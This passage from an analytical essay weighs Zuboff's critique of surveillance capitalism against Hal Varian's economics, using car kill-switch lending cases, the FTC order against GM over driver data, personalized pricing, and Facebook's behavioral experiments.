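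She then writes that Varian "celebrates such possibilities as new forms of contract". He does welcome the lender's lock on the car, but she invented the fridge example, and her wording makes it easy to mistake for his. Her point is better supported when she quotes his forecast, from a Pew Research report on life in 2025, that "continuous monitoring will be the norm". He was predicting that people would accept monitoring for its convenience, safety and services. That is very different from locking someone's fridge, but it does suggest he expected monitoring to be nearly universal.

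### Whether these arrangements escape the law

Zuboff says that Varian's version of the contract strips away "governance and the rule of law". In *Home or Exile in the Digital Future*, the opening chapter of her 2019 book, she similarly writes that Google met few legal impediments. The legal scholar Kapczynski disagrees in her review of the book, *The Law of Informational Capitalism*. She argues that companies like Google and Facebook depend for their power on law, including contract law, trade secrecy and constitutional protection for speech, and that describing them as lawless hides the legal decisions that a democracy could change.

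That criticism applies even more clearly to car loans. In *The Vehicle Monitoring and Collection Technology Era*, Elvy (2024) examines the commercial law, privacy laws, federal rules and state device statutes that already apply to this technology, and concludes that they don't protect consumers consistently. An executive at one device maker told a reporter that up to 70 percent of cars bought with subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit, have such technology.

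Elvy's cases are alarming. A man in Georgia said a device had left him stranded at night two years after he paid off his loan. A lender tracked down the car of a woman who had fled from an abusive husband to a shelter, because her loan agreement reportedly confined her driving to four counties and the shelter was outside them. In the second case, the lender had written a contract on behavior it could not have observed before, exactly as Varian describes. The result was close to what Zuboff fears, but the lender's power to do it came from a contract.

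Elvy concedes that the devices could reduce the cost of repossession and perhaps give more people access to credit. She proposes that the law treat remotely switching off a car as repossession, so that the existing ban on breaching the peace during repossession would apply. She would also restrict lenders' ability to make the device a condition of the loan. In 2021, Illinois legislators proposed a stricter rule that would ban activating the devices solely to secure payment.

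She sees the same technology spreading to ordinary buyers, as carmakers charge subscriptions for features they can turn off remotely, such as heated seats. Ford has filed for a patent on a system that could disable the air conditioning in the cars of borrowers who fall behind on payments, according to Gertler and colleagues. These examples give some support to Zuboff's expectation that the un-contract will spread, though these companies are far from forming a single system.

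### Disabled cars and driving data

In August 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued USASF Servicing, a car-loan company in Georgia. According to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*, the company had wrongly activated starter-interrupt devices nearly 80,000 times. State AG Report's *CFPB Sues Auto-Loan Servicer for Alleged "Kill Switch" Activation* breaks this down into 7,500 disabled cars and more than 71,000 false warning beeps. Some of the customers were not in default. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Former Georgia-based auto-loan servicer USASF ordered to pay $42M after lawsuit* reports that in 1,500 cases, USASF allegedly disabled a car after assuring the customer that it wouldn't.

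USASF went bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the court ruled on uncontested facts. It found the company liable in August 2024 and in November ordered a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief for customers, covering billing and insurance abuses as well as the devices. That is the latest ruling the CFPB lists, and the bankrupt company may not be able to pay the full amount.

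The case undermines Zuboff's premise that machines bring certainty, since this lender's devices penalized customers who had kept their promises. It also undermines Varian's premise that both sides can verify what happened, because a customer may have a receipt and still be unable to start the car. The law did apply, but too late to prevent the harm. This fits Zuboff's complaint that legislation and regulation lag behind the technology better than it fits her claim that the rule of law has gone.

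General Motors is a better example of what Zuboff means by taking data without consent. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had collected and sold precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without adequately telling drivers or getting their consent. The FTC said that GM had used a misleading enrollment process to sign people up for its OnStar service and Smart Driver feature. Insurers can use such data to set rates.

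GM settled, and the FTC made the order final on January 14, 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). The order bars GM from giving location and driving-behavior data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and for 20 years requires it to get drivers' consent and give them more control over their data, according to CBT News' *FTC bans GM from selling driver data amid privacy violations*.

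Secret monitoring of this kind also fails by Varian's own standard. In his rental-car example, the renter knows about the transmitter and slows down to get the lower fee. Drivers who don't know about the recording have no reason to drive differently. An insurer that buys the data can still charge risky drivers more, but it doesn't get the safer driving that was supposed to make everyone better off.

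## Personalization and continuous experiments

Varian's case for personalization depends on people knowingly letting a company learn about them in exchange for a better service. Drivers whose cars secretly send data about them can't bargain over that data. In 2010, Varian gave modest examples of personalization, which he called a "market of one". Amazon suggests products based on a customer's earlier purchases, and search engines show ads that match the query.

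By 2014 Varian had a more ambitious example in Google Now, an assistant Google had launched on phones two years earlier. It monitored a user's email, searches and location, and showed reminders, traffic and weather before the user asked. In the passages Zuboff quotes, Varian writes that Google should "know what you want and tell you before you ask the question". He concedes that the assistant has to know a lot about its users and that "this worries some people", but he argues that people already tell their doctors, lawyers and accountants such things because they get something in return.

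### Doctors, lawyers and assistants

Zuboff calls Google the "precise opposite" of these trusted professionals. A doctor who betrays a patient's confidence answers to the profession and the courts. She argues that Google has no such ties to its users, and that its formal indifference to them shields it from the consequences of their mistrust.

She overstates Google's freedom from the law, since her own article reports the settlement over the Wi-Fi scanners. But the difference in duties is real, and it remains now that Google Now is gone. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcaster Theo Von that people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist or a lawyer, but without the legal privilege that protects those conversations. He wanted the law to create a similar privilege for conversations with ChatGPT. That would keep them from the courts but not from OpenAI,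 whereas a doctor also has a duty not to exploit what a patient says.

Varian sometimes meant something narrower by privacy. Crikey reported that when he was asked about the security of medical data at a talk in Melbourne, he said that "Google is the best thing that ever happened to privacy", because people ask it questions they would never ask in public, such as how to tell if they are pregnant. He is right that a search box spares people embarrassment, but a teenager who hides that question from her parents still reveals it to Google.

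Varian had a partial answer to Zuboff's complaint that users cannot see what Google knows about them. In his 2019 interview with Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, he pointed out that users can look up the interests Google has listed for them, edit or delete them, or opt out of interest-based advertising. Cowen replied that these were binary choices with no market in them, and Varian agreed. The settings give users some control, but only if they know where to look, and the list of interests doesn't show what else Google does with the records behind it.

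Zuboff calls the bargain a "Faustian pact" because people can hardly do without these tools. When Facebook went down for a few hours in some American cities in the summer of 2014, many people called 911.

The Faust metaphor is awkward because Faust knew what he was selling, whereas Zuboff argues that users don't understand the bargain. She also argues that they resent it but can't refuse. Both claims may be true, of different people or of the same person at different times, but they describe separate problems. Better disclosure would help people who don't know the terms, but not those who know them and have no alternative.

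### What rich people have now

Varian expected the worries to fade because the assistants would be so useful. In a September 2013 talk to business economists, which became the 2014 paper, he offered a simple forecasting rule that whatever the rich have now, the middle class will have in five years and the poor in ten. The rule had worked for radio, dishwashers and mobile phones. Rich people have personal assistants, so everyone else would get Google Now. John Naughton reproduced the passage on his blog under the heading *Privacy is sooo… yesterday*.

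The rule looks better than it is because the list contains only luxuries that spread and omits others that rich people had in 2013, such as yachts. In the same passage, Varian promised everyone access to driverless cars in "a few more years", and most people still don't have it. His prediction about assistants was more accurate. In 2016 he wrote that only the wealthy could afford an executive assistant but that everyone would eventually have a digital one, and within about six years a free chatbot could draft anybody's letters.

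Zuboff accepts that luxuries become necessities, and cites Adam Smith on how it happens. She objects that the process will now push people into handing over data, whereas in 18th-century Britain middle-class families' demand for china and furniture led to more production, more jobs and higher wages. Her comparison leaves out the most obvious benefit, which is that the families got china they wanted. People may want an assistant in the same way, whatever its effect on employment.

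Evgeny Morozov makes a better objection in *Facebook isn't a charity. The poor will pay by surrendering their data*, a 2015 column for The Guardian. He observes that people who hire a human assistant pay in cash, and do not expect the assistant to leave with copies of all their letters and make money from them. He argues that virtual assistants do this, and that it is "the only reason they exist". He adds that the rich probably hire assistants because they like free time, which a gadget may not give the poor.

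Morozov's "only reason" was too strong, since companies now sell assistants by subscription. Yet the subscriptions have made his contrast between rich and poor more accurate. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States, but not in its more expensive subscriptions. People who can afford those subscriptions pay for their own assistants, much as the rich always have, while advertisers help pay for everyone else's.

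The last sentence of Varian's forecast exists in two versions. In the 2013 talk, as Naughton and Morozov both quote it, he predicts that "scare stories" about "privacy concerns" will come to seem quaint and old-fashioned. In Zuboff's quotation from the 2014 paper, he predicts this of "the statements you read today about them", where "them" refers to the assistants. The version from the talk would have helped Zuboff more, because in it Varian names privacy as the worry and dismisses it as scaremongering, while "statements" could be about anything, including how well the assistants work. The cause of the difference is unverified. Varian or an editor may have softened the sentence for print, or Zuboff may have copied it wrongly.

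Zuboff introduces the quotation by writing that Varian is "confident that psychic numbing will ease the way". "Psychic numbing" is her phrase for people having grown used to tracking or given up resisting it. Varian himself was confident because he thought everyone would want an assistant.

### The forecast about tracking

Varian made a similar prediction for *The Future of Privacy* (2014), in which Pew Research Center asked experts whether policy makers and technology companies would create a trusted system of privacy rights by 2025. Of the 2,511 who responded, 55 percent said no. Pew invited people to opt in, so the figure is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

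Zuboff quotes Varian's answer, in which he expects continuous monitoring to be the norm, but she omits two passages. In the first, which appears in the fuller text in Poynter, Varian expected less privacy "in today's sense" but also less harm, because society would develop norms and regulations for dealing with it. He also thought the benefits of digital assistants would be so overwhelming that restricting them would be "out of the question". In the second, according to an extract in The New American, he wrote that there would be "restrictions on how such information can be used".

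Varian expected rules about the use of data but no serious limits on the services that collect it. Zuboff's cuts make him look less concerned about harm than he was. They also remove his bluntest sentence against regulation, which would have helped her argument.

Varian was largely right about the products. In January 2026 Google gave Gemini, the successor to its earlier assistants, an optional feature that can draw on a user's Gmail, photos, and search and YouTube history. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads to show them. But Meta at first left out the European Union and the United Kingdom, where privacy law is stricter, so restrictions were evidently possible in some places.

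Varian was wrong that the debate would seem quaint. In a 2019 Pew survey reported in infoDOCKET's *Digital Privacy*, about six in ten American adults thought it impossible to get through daily life without companies or the government collecting data about them, and many doubted that they benefited. When Pew asked again in 2023, 67 percent said they understood little or nothing of what companies did with their data, up from 59 percent. Varian had written that "Everyone will expect to be tracked", and most people do expect it, but as something they can't avoid. This is closer to the "resigned cynicism" Zuboff describes than to the contentment Varian had in mind for customers.

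Joe Kochan of the technology company US Ignite, another respondent to the Pew Research Center, made a better prediction than either of them. He said people would increasingly want privacy while continuing to give up control of their data.

### Personal prices

In 2010, Varian discusses charging each customer a different price, a form of personalization that Zuboff's article omits. Suppose a product costs $2 to make, and one buyer values it at $10 and another at $4. A seller with no competitors and one price for everybody will charge $10 and make $8. Charging $4 would attract both buyers but earn only $2 from each. So the second buyer goes without, although the product is worth more to that buyer than it costs to make.

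A seller who knows what each buyer would pay can charge one $10 and the other $4. Both get the product and the total gain rises from $8 to $10, but the seller keeps all of it. If rivals can enter the market freely, they will undercut these prices until each buyer pays about $2 and the buyers get the $10 gain instead.

In that last case nobody needs personal prices, because a single price of $2 would work just as well. Personal prices matter when there are also fixed costs. If the product takes $9 to develop, a seller with one price gains only $8 and can't recover that cost, but a seller with personal prices can. Varian refers to a "third welfare theorem" for such markets. With perfect price discrimination, sellers produce the right amount, and with free entry, competition pushes their profits to zero and passes all the benefits to consumers. He admits these cases are extreme. He also cites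 a model he built with Alessandro Acquisti, in which sophisticated consumers limit how much firms can extract from them, so firms have to offer better service to justify higher prices.

Varian later treated search as the consumer's main defense. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked him what to do if Amazon could price-discriminate perfectly, and he jokingly answered, "Use Google." But a shopper who takes that advice gives another company a record of what they want to buy. Search also helps less when shoppers don't know that prices vary. For a Consumer Reports investigation published in December 2025, volunteers put the same groceries from the same stores into their Instacart carts at the same time, and some items cost certain shoppers as much as 23 percent more. Instacart said the differences came from random tests, not personal data, and ended the tests that same month. Zuboff could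 have used personal pricing to show how a seller profits directly from what it knows about a customer.

### Why correlation is not enough

Instacart was running the kind of test that Varian recommends as the remaining use of transaction data. Records alone can be misleading. Suppose a website shows an ad for running shoes to people who have been searching for running shoes, and 5 percent of them buy a pair, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. The people who saw the ad were already shopping for shoes, so the difference doesn't show that the ad worked.

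An experiment separates the two explanations. The website randomly divides the shoe searchers into a treatment group, which sees the ad, and a control group, which doesn't. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. If 5 percent of the treatment group and 4.8 percent of the control group buy shoes, the ad raised the purchase rate by 0.2 percentage points instead of 4.

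Varian points out that websites can do this cheaply by assigning queries, users or whole regions to different versions. In 2008 Google ran 6,000 experiments on web search, which led to between 450 and 500 changes, or about one for every dozen experiments. Its advertising team ran a similar number, testing features such as the background color of ads and the ranking algorithm. By 2016 the company was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, according to Varian. He also thinks experiments should change how managers work, since managers no longer need to debate which background color users will like.

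Zuboff moves quickly from these tests to the more sinister example of Facebook, which she says experiments in "modifying users' behavior" to eventually make money from what it learns. She sees a general shift from analyzing what people did to intervening in what they are doing now.

The two kinds of experiment are harder to separate than Varian's examples suggest. A company that tests the color of an ad is looking for the color that makes more people click, which already changes their behavior slightly. Varian's 2010 lecture contains better evidence for this than Zuboff quotes. He describes users and web applications as two "economic agents". The company already has the application's code, he writes, so "all that is necessary is to model the user behavior". He was explaining tools that estimate how many clicks an advertiser's bid would buy. Such estimates are far from controlling anyone,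 but they require a model of how people respond to what the company shows them.

The experimental method matters less than what the company is trying to increase and whether users would mind if they knew. Few people would object to a test that helps them find a web page sooner, but they might well object to one that uses the same method to keep them scrolling past midnight.

### How much control the Facebook experiments show

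Zuboff cites two Facebook studies without giving their results. The first, published in *Nature* in 2012 by Robert Bond and colleagues, was an experiment with 61 million users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Most saw a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Smaller groups saw the message without the pictures, or no message. The researchers checked a sample against public voting records and found that people who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without pictures had no effect on turnout. The researchers estimated that the message with pictures produced about 340,000 extra votes, including votes by friends of the people who saw it.

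In the other study, published in 2014, Adam Kramer and colleagues altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. They hid some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another, and measured the words people then used in their own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was only about one word in a thousand. Facebook had not asked the users for specific consent, and the journal later published an editorial expressing concern about it.

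Neither experiment was about selling anything, and neither comes close to the "pure stimulus-response" that Zuboff expects under Big Other. But an effect that is negligible for one person can matter across 60 million people, especially in a close election. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Zuboff cites, warned in 2014 that Facebook could show such a message only to supporters of the candidate it preferred. The voting study suggests that this method could work, and outsiders would have had trouble detecting it, but the study doesn't show that Facebook did this.

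Later experiments have had mixed results. During the 2020 election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months. More than 20,000 people on each platform took part. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarization. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. They used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility toward political opponents up or down the feed, which changed users' feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

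So platforms seem to have more influence over how long people stay than over what they believe. Single experiments could still understate the platforms' total influence. A company that runs 10,000 tests a year and keeps whatever raises its chosen measure may change people's habits a great deal over a decade, through steps each too small to notice. To find out how much, it would have to withhold years of changes from a control group. Zuboff's fear could therefore have come true, but this uncertainty isn't evidence that it has.

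The legal scholars Cuéllar and Huq (2020), in *Economies of Surveillance*, reach a similar judgment about her 2019 book. They credit her with detailed and persuasive accounts of how losses of privacy, unfairness and psychological harm arise. But they think she attributes too much to the "nefarious work of unseen manipulators", and that what she describes is "more complex" on closer scrutiny. They compare her argument to what the historian Richard Hofstadter called the "paranoid style" in American politics, though they note, as Hofstadter did, that people can advocate a sound program in that style.

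Cuéllar and Huq also want more attention to the benefits of these technologies and to the danger of giving the state too much control over them. The voting experiment illustrates why both matter. Many people would welcome a message that gets 340,000 more citizens to vote, but they might not trust either Facebook or the government to decide who sees it.
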